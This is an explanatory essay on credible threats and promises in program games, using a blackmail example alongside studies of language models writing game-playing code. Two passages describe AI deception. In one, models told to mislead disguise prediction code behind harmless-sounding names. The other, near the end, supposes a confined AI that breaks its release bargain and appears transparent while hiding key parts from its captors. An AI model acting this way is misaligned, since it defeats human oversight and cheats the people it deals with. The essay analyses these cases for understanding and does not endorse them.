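His program returns "stay silent" in the first test and "reveal" in the second, so q is 0, p is 1 and the force of the threat is 100. Her program therefore pays the 10. When his program runs hers, it gets the answer "pay" and stays silent. If he had submitted a program that always picks the better act for him at the time, it would have returned "stay silent" in both tests, and her program would have refused.

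She doesn't need to know about his temper, his other victims or whether he has carried out a threat before. The code also specifies what counts as a refusal. If her program offers 9 instead of 10, she can read how his will respond, so salami tactics that would work against a vaguer commitment are of little use. This assumes that the code she reads is the code that will run.

The tests alone would not be enough if his program could recognize AlwaysPay and AlwaysRefuse and treat them as special cases. She also has to read the program to check that it responds only to whether hers pays.

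The Baron's choice of method affects p and q, because each method can fail in its own way:

| When his program stays silent | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Only if her program matches a text that he has published | 1 | 0 for an exact copy, 1 for any other program that pays |
| Only if it finds a proof that she pays | 1 | 0 if it finds the proof, 1 if her code is too tangled |
| Unless it finds a proof that she refuses | 1 if it finds the proof, 0 if her code is too tangled | 0 |
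| With probability ε; otherwise it runs her program and stays silent if she pays | 1 − ε | 0 |

If the Baron compares texts, he may ruin himself because of a stray comment in the Countess's program, even though she was willing to pay. If he searches for a proof that she pays, he may make a similar mistake when her code is hard to analyze. Searching for a proof that she refuses avoids this danger but gives her a reason to write tangled code. Simulation looks best for him here. It gives the threat a force of 100(1 − ε), or 95 if ε is 0.05, and a Countess who pays is safe.

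He should be careful about what the program does when it stops early. If it reveals the affair instead of staying silent, the threat is just as strong, but the program can then ruin him even when she pays, like the device that sometimes goes off by mistake.

### Which outcomes readable code can support

Tennenholtz also worked out which outcomes are possible in program equilibrium in general. His result resembles the "folk theorems" about repeated games and shares their name. As Cooper and colleagues state it, programs can achieve a set of payoffs in equilibrium if and only if the payoffs are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them, on average, by each choosing an action or randomizing independently. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. The theorem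 assumes that all available programs always finish running.

Each player supports such an outcome by submitting a program that plays its part in it if the others have submitted the agreed programs. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold that player to the minimax payoff.

In the Baron's game, the worst that the Countess can do to him is refuse to pay. He can then stay silent and get 0, so his minimax payoff is 0. The worst he can do to her is reveal the affair, in which case she should refuse to pay and loses 100. Let x be the probability that she pays and y the probability that he reveals. He gets 10x − 100y and she gets −10x − 100y. His payoff is at least 0 whenever y is no more than x/10, and hers is then never below −20, so the second condition adds nothing. The equilibrium outcomes therefore include the following:

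| Outcome | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|
| She never pays and he never reveals | 0 | 0 |
| She pays half the time and he never reveals | 5 | −5 |
| She pays and he never reveals | 10 | −10 |
| She pays and he still reveals 10% of the time | 0 | −20 |

The first outcome gives the Baron his minimax payoff, so it qualifies only because the theorem allows payoffs equal to the minimax. Simple programs can produce it. If she submits AlwaysRefuse and he submits a program that always stays silent, neither can gain by switching. The two short programs above produce the third outcome. He already gets the most he can, and she would lose 100 by switching to a refusal.

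In the last outcome, the Countess pays even though the Baron may still reveal the affair. His program reveals it with a probability of 10% if she submits the program that pays, and with certainty if she submits any other. She would rather lose 20 on average than 100. He gains nothing from this, but he can't do better with different code if her program would then refuse to pay.

Readable code therefore makes the Baron's threat possible but does not ensure that it succeeds. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and they submit their programs at the same time. If he submits the threat and she submits AlwaysRefuse, each player loses 100, even though each program belongs to some equilibrium.

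### When being able to read makes players worse off

The Countess would clearly prefer to be unable to read the Baron's program, provided he knew she couldn't. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this kind of effect in games where only one player can simulate the other and usually gives up some payoff to do so. The simulated player does not know whether it has been simulated.

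The paper begins with a case where simulation helps. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares the assistant's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do.

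This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble defects only 7% of the time. Alice pays for the simulation with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation becomes somewhat cheaper, Bobble defects less often, because the probability of defection has to make Alice indifferent between checking and not checking. Alice does not simulate more often. The equilibrium in which she walks away still exists.

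Bobble's difficulty was in making a promise believable. Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation can make both players better off whenever a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games it can hurt the player who does the reading, as in this one, where Row can simulate Column:

| (Row, Column) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |
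| Down | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

Column does better with Left whatever Row does, so without simulation Column plays Left, Row plays Down, and Row gets 2. But if Row is sure to read Column's choice before moving, Column can choose Right. Row's best reply is then Up, which gives Row 1 and Column 2. Being able to read leaves Row worse off, even if reading is free and voluntary, because Column can then commit to a move it would otherwise have no reason to make.

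The Baron similarly gains from being readable, because a Countess who always reads his tactic before deciding lets him commit to "blackmail". In games like Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, the driver who is sure to read the other's program has to swerve. Kovařík and colleagues note that this isn't always bad for the driver who reads, since it also removes the equilibrium in which both drivers randomize and sometimes crash.

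They do not analyze threats as such. They assume that a player who has simulated the other always makes the best reply to what it finds, which rules out threats that would hurt the reader to carry out, and they suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. Reading can also do damage by exposing secrets. In another of their examples, two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100, but one has to protect the profits with a four-letter password. If the other can simulate the choice of password, he will steal the money. The person who would choose the password foresees this and never joins, so neither earns the 100.

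DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a similar problem facing two countries on the verge of war. One has a strong army and could avoid a war by letting inspectors see it. But the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the other country could attack. The strong country may therefore prefer to fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest commitment devices that disclose private information only to a counterpart whose own device commits it to the agreed outcome. They prove a folk theorem for such devices, in which the players punish anyone who submits a different device and withhold their private information from that player.

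Reading a program is also less useful if it reveals only the odds of each action. Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation predicts the exact action, even when the other player randomizes. If Alice could find out only how often Bobble defects, Bobble could set the rate at 20%. By trusting Bobble, she would then have an 80% chance of gaining $25,000 and a 20% chance of losing $100,000. Her average gain would be zero, so she would have no reason to pay for the information.

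*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) proves a more general result that is close to a theory of threats. Suppose one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. The second player can plan to respond as harshly as possible to every move except one. This plan pushes the first player down to the payoff they could have guaranteed themselves anyway. The first player then gains nothing by simulating the second, so allowing this kind of simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both. Similarly, a Baron who could name any price would ask for almost 100, and the Countess would hardly benefit from reading his program.

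### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, almost all work on program games was theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can read and write such programs. They first gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

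The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Weaker models did much better when they reasoned step by step, with Mistral Small rising from 40% to 80%. The models did worse on programs that randomize. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

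The test shows what a program does to someone who cooperates, which corresponds to q, but not what it does to someone who refuses, which the target of a threat also needs to know. If a target misread each branch of a perfectly committed threat 12% of the time, for example, it would put p at 0.88 and q at 0.12. A threat to inflict 100 would then have a force of 76, still far more than the Baron needs to collect 10.

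Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. The models rewrote their programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous code and the history of play, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times. They told some models to maximize their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to mislead the opponent whenever it helped.

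Another model, GPT-4o, classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Programs from the cooperative models mostly contained defenses and rarely attempted exploitation. Programs from the deceptive models attempted it most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner plot these rates without giving figures, and the classification had no category for punishment. The deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types of model scored best against the cooperative type, which lost a little to the other two.

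The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that, when they relied mainly on earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Where players meet repeatedly, a record of past behavior seems to have made reading code much less necessary.

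Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types became more common over time. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

The only precise figures for cooperation come from a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3. Without agreeing on the text beforehand, two copies each wrote a program meant to cooperate with programs similar to itself. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. This suggests that programs can avoid the fragility of exact text-matching. But the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on Tit-for-Tat, so it is hard to tell how much comparing code contributed.

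*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method in which a language model repeatedly revises its program in response to the opponent's code. The paper reports that the method works well in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. None of these experiments required a program to carry out a threat that would leave its owner worse off, as the Baron's program would have to.

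One program from the Coin Game shows how a model might try to exploit a reader of its code. A model with the deceptive instructions noticed that its opponent always moved by a simple fixed rule, so it planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also planned to hide the prediction code behind harmless-sounding names and a decoy function that looked like an ordinary rule for chasing coins. The finished program kept the names but left out the decoy.

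## What reading the code does not prove

When the Countess tests the Baron's program, she assumes that she has read it correctly, that she can work out what it will do, and that this program will determine what happens to the letters, and she could be wrong about any of these. Her mistakes don't affect threats and promises equally because, as Slantchev noted, a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds.

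### Misreading a commitment

Even a slight chance of error in observing the first mover's choice can remove the whole advantage of committing first, according to Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with a game much like Bagwell's own example. A leader chooses a bold or a modest action, and a follower then yields or stands firm:

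| (Leader, Follower) | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | (4.80, 2.40) | (1.60, 0.80) |
| Modest | (6.40, 3.20) | (3.20, 4.80) |

A follower who sees the leader's choice yields if the leader is bold and stands firm if the leader is modest. The leader therefore chooses the bold action and gets 4.80. If both moved at the same time, the leader would do better with the modest action whatever the follower did, and would get 3.20.

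Suppose the follower receives a signal about the leader's choice, and the signal is wrong with a small probability ε. If she is sure that the leader will be bold, she treats a "modest" signal as an error and yields anyway, so the leader can switch to the modest action and get 6.40. The only equilibrium where neither player randomizes therefore has a modest leader and a firm follower, just as if they had moved at the same time. This holds however small ε is, as long as it isn't zero.

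In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that the result depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomize. In Huck and Müller's game, the leader can be bold with probability 1 − ε. A "modest" signal is then as likely to be a correct report of a rare modest choice as an error about a bold one. At even odds, the follower does equally well by yielding or standing firm, so she can stand firm about half the time. This is enough to stop the leader from being modest more often. The leader gets about 4.78 on average if ε is 1% and 4.60 if it is 10%, so the leader keeps most of the advantage.

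A similar result holds with more players. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that small errors leave at least one of the original subgame-perfect outcomes almost intact, unless the payoffs happen to coincide in special ways. But players won't necessarily reach that outcome. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) applies many models of learning and evolution to Bagwell's example and finds that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

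Huck and Müller's students mostly learned to commit. In each condition, 20 leaders played five rounds, with a new follower each time. When 1% of signals were wrong, the number of bold leaders rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When 10% were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. Both numbers should have fallen toward zero if Bagwell's prediction were right.

Costly reading causes much the same problem as errors. If the follower is sure what she will find, she won't pay to look, and a leader who knows this has no reason to commit. Randomizing can help here too. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) analyzes a contest in which the second player can pay for a more precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

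The Baron's threat is less fragile than the leader's bold action. Suppose the Countess expects him to submit the blackmail program and pays no matter what code she reads. He would gain nothing by secretly submitting a program that never reveals the affair, because both programs stay silent once she has paid. The threat therefore survives small errors even if nobody randomizes.

This changes if some targets refuse. Suppose a fraction r of them refuse whatever they read. By secretly dropping the threat, the Baron saves 100 on each of them. He will do so unless the other targets sometimes refuse when they read that he is not bound. Let z be the probability that they do, and ε the probability that they misread his program. The share of targets who pay is

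- (1 − r)(1 − εz) if he is bound, and
- (1 − r)(1 − (1 − ε)z) if he isn't.

If he is bound, he gets 10 from each target who pays and loses 100 on each who refuses. If he isn't, he gets the 10s and loses nothing. The two are equally good for him when

z = 10r / ((1 − r)(1 − 12ε)).

If r is 2% and ε is 1%, z is about 23%, and the Baron earns about 7.55 per target, compared with 7.80 if nobody misread his program. But if targets misread it more than one time in twelve, even a few unconditional refusals would make him drop the threat, however the other targets respond, because too many targets would refuse him even if he really was bound.

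A promise has less protection than a threat. If the Baron would gain 5 from the scandal and the Countess pays regardless of what she reads, he can gain 5 by secretly dropping the assurance, even if nobody ever refuses. Bagwell's argument then applies in full. To give him a reason to keep the assurance, she has to refuse with probability 1/(2 − 3ε) when she reads that he isn't bound, or about 51% of the time if ε is 1%. After paying, she will at least find out if he breaks the promise, but she will never learn whether the threat was real.

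### Code that nobody can predict

Even a perfect copy of the program helps the Countess only if she can work out what it will do, and no method can do this for every program. Suppose she had a predictor that was always right about whether a program would reveal the affair after a refusal. The Baron could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor can exist.

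This type of argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Its best-known form shows that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish running. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as "reveals the affair only if she refuses."

These results rule out a method that works for all programs, but the Countess can still check a particular one. The Baron's short program is easy to follow, and a Baron who wants to be believed has no reason to write one that does the opposite of what its reader predicts. If his code is too tangled for her to follow, she must go back to guessing p and q. So anyone who wants a threat or promise to be credible has to choose code the other side can check, even if more complicated code would handle some situations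 better.

If every program has to finish within a fixed number of steps, the Countess could in principle run the Baron's code on each possible case, but this might take too long. Proofs can run into a similar limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two simple programs. The first searches for a proof that its opponent is a specific third program, and it defects if it finds one and cooperates if it doesn't. Its opponent is a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. FairBot isn't that third program, so the search fails and the first program cooperates.

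To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that this search fails, but a proof that no short proof exists may itself be long. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether it fits within FairBot's limit on proof length depends on an open problem in logic. If the proof is too long, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it, even though each has the other's full code.

The Baron could run into this problem if his program stays silent only when it finds a proof that the Countess pays, because the harm then follows from a failed search. To prove that he would carry out the threat, her program would have to prove that his search fails, and this may take a longer proof than her program can look for. She might then doubt p even though the code would carry out the threat. He would do better to make the harm depend on something simpler, such as whether a payment has arrived by noon on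 Friday.

An agent too complicated to predict can also set up a simple device to act for it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, suggests that such a device can be simple enough for others to check from the outside. Its example is the Soviet Union's nuclear control systems, which sensor readings alone could presumably trigger. But a simple device can't take many circumstances into account. If it checks only whether the money has arrived by Friday, it will ruin both the Baron and the Countess even when the payment is late because her bank is slow.

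### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about which version of the Baron's code matters in its programs. One view was that an agent's source code already determines everything it will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. If so, there is no moment at which the Baron commits himself, and his edited code matters only as evidence about the original. The other view was that a program can change its own text, load the new version and delete the old one, after which only the new version acts.

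To know p and q, the Countess needs to know which code will run after she has chosen, which favors the second view. But the danger raised by the first view is real, because a Baron who has edited his code once may be able to edit it again. If he can edit it after a refusal, he will remove the threat to save 100, so p is 0. If he can edit it after a payment and would gain 5 from the scandal, he will remove the assurance, so q is 1. The Countess therefore has to check who can change the program, and when, as carefully as she checks the program itself.

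The original code also matters because the Baron might not have edited it if he had known that she would refuse to pay.

Trusting a mechanism is different from trusting its surroundings. Suppose the Baron puts the letters in a machine that burns them if the Countess pays and posts them to a newspaper if she doesn't. She can take the machine apart and check that it works, but she still won't know whether he has kept copies, whether he can break in after she refuses, or whether he could make the machine register a payment she never made.

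Programmers can greatly increase trust in the mechanism by proving that its program meets a precise specification and having software check the proof. But the checking software can contain mistakes. Tristan Stérin, for example, found seven ways to make the proof checker Rocq accept a false theorem, and its developers then fixed these flaws. Even a correct proof doesn't show that the specification covers everything the Countess cares about.

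Gaps of this kind are usually a bigger problem for an assurance than for a threat. The Baron needs only one device that will reliably do harm to make his threat credible, but to make his assurance credible he has to show that nothing else under his control will do that harm. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before it makes itself readable. The Baron could likewise leave a second set of letters with a friend before he invites the Countess to inspect his machine. She should worry about the second set if he would profit from the scandal, but not if it would ruin him, since then he wouldn't want to use the letters.

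A hardware feature called attestation partly solves this problem. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with this key. If the Countess trusts the manufacturer and the fingerprint matches that of the code she has read, she can be confident that the chip has loaded the same code. But the Baron could still unplug the machine after a refusal, which lowers p, or talk to a journalist himself after a payment, which raises q.

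Smart contracts are harder to stop because many computers with different owners run the same published program. But the people who run those computers can still agree to change the result. The DAO was a crowdfunded investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016, attackers drained about $50 million from the fund. Anyone could have read the code beforehand, but it had a flaw that let the attackers withdraw money again before the program had recorded the previous withdrawal. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to a version of the blockchain that gave the investors their money back.

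A threat to destroy money through a smart contract, or a promise to pay through one, is therefore not quite irrevocable. This matters little in an ordinary dispute, because thousands of strangers are unlikely to rewrite their records to reverse the loss of the Countess's deposit. Publishing a secret is harder to reverse, because changing a blockchain cannot make people forget what they have read.

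A smart contract can also run exactly as written and still fail to deliver what people expected. In 2022 the digital currency UST, designed to stay worth one dollar, collapsed along with its companion LUNA. The crash wiped out about $45 billion of market value in less than a week, though neither program had a bug. Someone who had promised to pay 1,000 UST could have paid the full amount after the crash in coins worth almost nothing.

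### Open weights that nobody understands

The behavior of a neural network depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, but usually can't tell by looking at them what it will do in a new situation. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares neural networks to the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons but still mostly can't explain how they produce its behavior. The essay adds that someone who can interpret an agent's decisions can't necessarily predict them in a particular negotiation.

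The Countess could instead run the network on trial cases. This works only as long as the network can't distinguish a trial from a real case. Otherwise it could keep its promises in every trial and still break them in a real case.

Duclaux and colleagues model this kind of partial knowledge. In their version of a program game, each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. At one extreme, the list contains only the right program. At the other, the list is the same whichever program the opponent is, so it reveals nothing about the opponent.

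They prove that partial knowledge makes no difference if both players have what they call undetectable deviations. A player has these if they could replace any program they submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. The equilibria in which nobody randomizes then lead to the same outcomes as in the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

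The proof treats each player separately, so it helps compare threats with promises. If a player can deviate undetectably, their action in such an equilibrium must be their best reply to the other player's action. An ordinary Baron meets this condition when the Countess pays, because silence is his best reply to payment. The equilibrium in which she pays can therefore hold even if he can swap his program unnoticed. But the Baron who would profit from the scandal doesn't meet the condition, because his best reply to payment is to talk. For his assurance to work, the Countess must be able to tell his program apart from one that would betray her.

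The Baron's program also has to be able to read the Countess's. Otherwise she could switch to a program that refuses but looks the same, and his program would stay silent. He doesn't have this problem if he can wait to see whether the money arrives.

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency cooperation requires. They used eight programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. They varied the programs' transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes, from 0 to 1. Caution is the probability that a program must assign to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

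They blurred the information in two ways. One made programs hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and the other if their code looked alike. For each setting, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and the blurring based on behavior, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the blurring was based on code. With caution at 1, cooperation required full transparency under either kind of blurring.

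These thresholds come from a small set of toy programs. They also depend on an assumption about the open problem in logic mentioned above, namely that proofs of a failed search don't fit within a program's limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The experiments are also more informative about promises than about threats, because no program had to hurt itself to punish an opponent.

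Still, caution may let an opaque threat succeed where an opaque promise would not. Alice would have to be at least 80% sure of Bobble's assistant before trusting it with her savings, but the Countess should pay the ordinary Baron if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that he is bound.

A promise may not be worth relying on even if the estimated chance that it will be kept is fairly high. Suppose people have locked up a powerful AI system, and it promises that if they let it out, it will give them half of everything it gains. They look at its code, can't make much sense of it, and put the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. Letting it out then seems to be worth a quarter of the total to them on average, which might be better than their alternatives.

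They would also release a system that was going to cheat them, because it would look the same as one that was going to keep its promise. Breaking the promise doesn't make release less likely, and it doubles what the system keeps. If the system cares only about its own gains and knows how they decide, it will break the promise, so their estimate of 50% was far too high.

They don't need certainty to avoid this, but their decision does have to depend on whether the system will keep its word. Suppose they release a system that will keep its promise with probability k, and one that will break it with probability b. Keeping the promise gives the system half of the total and breaking it gives the system everything, so it does better to keep the promise only if

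k/2 > b.

They have to be more than twice as likely to release a system that will keep its promise as one that will break it. The same ratio applies to the Baron who would profit from the scandal, because compared with not being paid, he gains 5 if he takes the money and stays silent, and 10 if he takes it and talks.

If becoming readable is the only way for the system to get out, it has a reason to do so, but it has a stronger reason to appear readable while hiding the part that matters. It might even contain a section that a very capable reader would understand and its captors would not. It could then keep bargains with that reader and still cheat its captors.

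Guessing also causes problems for the target of a threat. Suppose the Countess can't read the Baron at all but thinks there is a 30% chance that he is bound. She is then right to pay 10. But she would also pay if he were bluffing, and a bluffer loses nothing when a target refuses. If even a few targets refuse, every Baron does better by bluffing, and the Countess has no good reason to put the chance as high as 30%. A Baron whom nobody can read therefore needs other evidence that he means his threat, such as a record of carrying out earlier ones.

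## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

If the Baron has no device to bind him and no program that the Countess can read, she has to judge him as a person. Suppose she knows that he does what he thinks he has most reason to do. Her estimate of p then depends on whether he would see having made the threat as a good reason to ruin himself after she refuses. Backward induction assumes that he wouldn't, since only the consequences still to come would matter to him. The philosopher David Gauthier argued for almost twenty years that this assumption is wrong. He came to think his argument works for most promises but not for most threats.

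### Gauthier's harvest

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, but the neighbor will help next week only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, where he will never meet anyone from the district, and he doesn't care what happens to his neighbor. Once his own crops are in, helping would take effort and gain him nothing. The neighbor foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

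Gauthier assumes that the farmer is a poor liar and the neighbor a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere promise would work. (He calls it an "assurance", to avoid the moral overtones of "promise". The assurance contained in a threat is one example.) His argument has six steps:

1. The farmer's aim is that his life should go as well as possible.
2. It would go better if he could sincerely promise to help, even though he would then have to do it.
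3. He can't sincerely promise something if he believes that he will have sufficient reason not to do it and that he will act on his reasons.
4. If he always has most reason to do whatever is best for him from that moment on, he will have sufficient reason not to help. He therefore can't make the promise, and he harvests alone.
5. We should judge a way of deliberating by how well his life goes if he uses it. This includes the promises it enables him to make as well as the acts it leads to.
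6. His life goes better if he deliberates in a way that leads him to keep such promises. That way of deliberating is therefore rational, and so is helping his neighbor as a result of it.

The fifth step is the controversial one. An opponent could accept the first four and conclude that the farmer should make himself irrational, by somehow persuading himself that he will have a good reason to help. Gauthier thinks this reply treats acts too much like beliefs. A belief can be useful and still be false, because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it. He sees no such independent standard for single acts. He argues that we should prefer an account of good reasoning that doesn't defeat the reasoner's own aim to one that does.

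By Gauthier's test, you should keep a promise only if, when the time comes, keeping it leaves you at least as well off as if you had never made one. Suppose someone promises to meet you tomorrow come what may, and then remembers that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He may stay away, because he would have done better to promise nothing. But suppose he offers $100 for something that you would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to him, he should pay the full price, because he is still no worse off than if he had made no offer. Nobody would deal with a buyer who felt free to go back on any price he later thought too high.

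The Baron who would gain 5 from the scandal passes this test. If the Countess pays and he stays silent, he gains 10. If he had offered no assurance, she wouldn't have paid, and he would have talked and gained 5. On Gauthier's account, it is therefore rational for him to stay silent, even though he could now get 15 by talking.

### Deterrence and the toxin

Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) raises the same problem about threats. It describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and whose threat will work only if the nation really intends to do so. Retaliating after an attack would kill innocent people. It may therefore be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on, though Kavka argues that a rational and good person could not form it without first corrupting himself. His "toxin puzzle" of 1983 poses the problem without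 war or morality. A rich scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning you have either been paid or not, so drinking gains you nothing. Kavka concludes that drinking can't be rational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention.

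Gauthier thinks you should drink. He points out that most people would gladly spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouths at eight, if that would convince the scholar. Deciding to drink would get them the same million more comfortably.

In 1984 Gauthier applied similar reasoning to nuclear retaliation. According to Duncan MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), the argument starts from cases where an agent maximizes expected utility by intending an act but not by performing it. Gauthier held that the intention is rational in such cases, and that this makes the act rational too. If it was rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, he argued, nobody can consistently reject the retaliation it requires.

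In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis describes the paradox that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfill it. Anthony Kenny avoids the paradox by holding that forming the intention is wrong, and Gauthier by holding that fulfilling it is right. Lewis and Kavka instead judge the threat and its execution separately. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Dworkin sides with Gauthier on this point, arguing that someone who is justified in making a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

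Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives what seems the best reason for separating the rationality of intending to retaliate from the rationality of retaliating. A policy of deterrence requires only the intention. If the policy works, nobody retaliates. If it fails, retaliating does nothing for the policy and is merely an unwelcome side effect of having had the intention. Gauthier had written that a threatener should still carry out her threat because the expected value of her failed policy had depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit denies that this gives her a reason to retaliate once the policy has failed.

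### Gauthier changes his mind about threats

By 1994 Gauthier had applied his own test and reached a different conclusion. In another of his farming stories, a farmer and his neighbor share a lane to the public road. The neighbor, who lives further along it, wants to stop helping to maintain the shared part because he knows the farmer needs it and will maintain it anyway. The farmer threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the neighbor stops helping regardless, the farmer would rather maintain the lane alone, as he would have done if he had never made the threat, than carry out the threat and have no usable lane.

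The same comparison can be made for the other cases:

| Case | Result of following through | Result if he had not committed himself | Follow through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, after the neighbor has helped | Both harvest together | He harvests alone | Yes |
| Toxin, after the money has arrived | A million dollars and a day's illness | Neither | Yes |
| Lane, after the neighbor has stopped helping | Nobody maintains the lane | He maintains it alone | No |
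| Baron, after the Countess has refused | −100 | 0 | No |

A threat, unlike most promises, has to be carried out only after it has failed. Someone who carries it out is therefore worse off than if he had never made it, unless he misjudged beforehand how much doing so would hurt him. A rational person who foresees this can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier writes that if this account is right, his earlier defense of deterrence was mistaken.

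Gauthier previously defended carrying out a failed threat if it had been worth making. On this view, the farmer first weighs the chance that the threat will succeed against what he would lose by carrying it out if it fails. If the threat is worth making on those odds, he can regard the matter as settled and carry it out after a refusal. Gauthier now objects that the farmer learns from the refusal that making the threat was not in fact his best course, and that he disregards this if he carries it out anyway. A farmer whose neighbor has kept his side of the bargain does not learn that making the bargain was a mistake.

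The new test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose the farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbor help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, for an average of 6.4. He would like to promise his help, but if he were unlucky, he would be worse off than if he had promised nothing, so he wouldn't keep his word. He can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. The neighbor gets 9 by harvesting alone, 10 if both help, and 0 if he helps and gets nothing back. With only an 80% chance of getting help back, he would average 8 by helping, so he declines. The farmer ends up with 5 and the neighbor with 9, whereas an unconditional promise would have given the farmer 6.4 on average and the neighbor 10.

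Gauthier's solution is to evaluate policies instead of single promises and threats. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. In a particular case, retaliating may cost it more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the firm is still better off than if it had never adopted the policy, Gauthier considers it rational to retaliate.

Suppose the Baron has a policy of blackmail and gets 10 from each victim who pays. If eleven have paid and the twelfth refuses, he can carry out his threat at a cost of 100 and still be 10 better off than he would have been without the policy. If only nine have paid and he expects no more victims, carrying it out would leave him 10 worse off, so he should stay silent. The Countess would have more reason to fear him if she knew that many others had paid.

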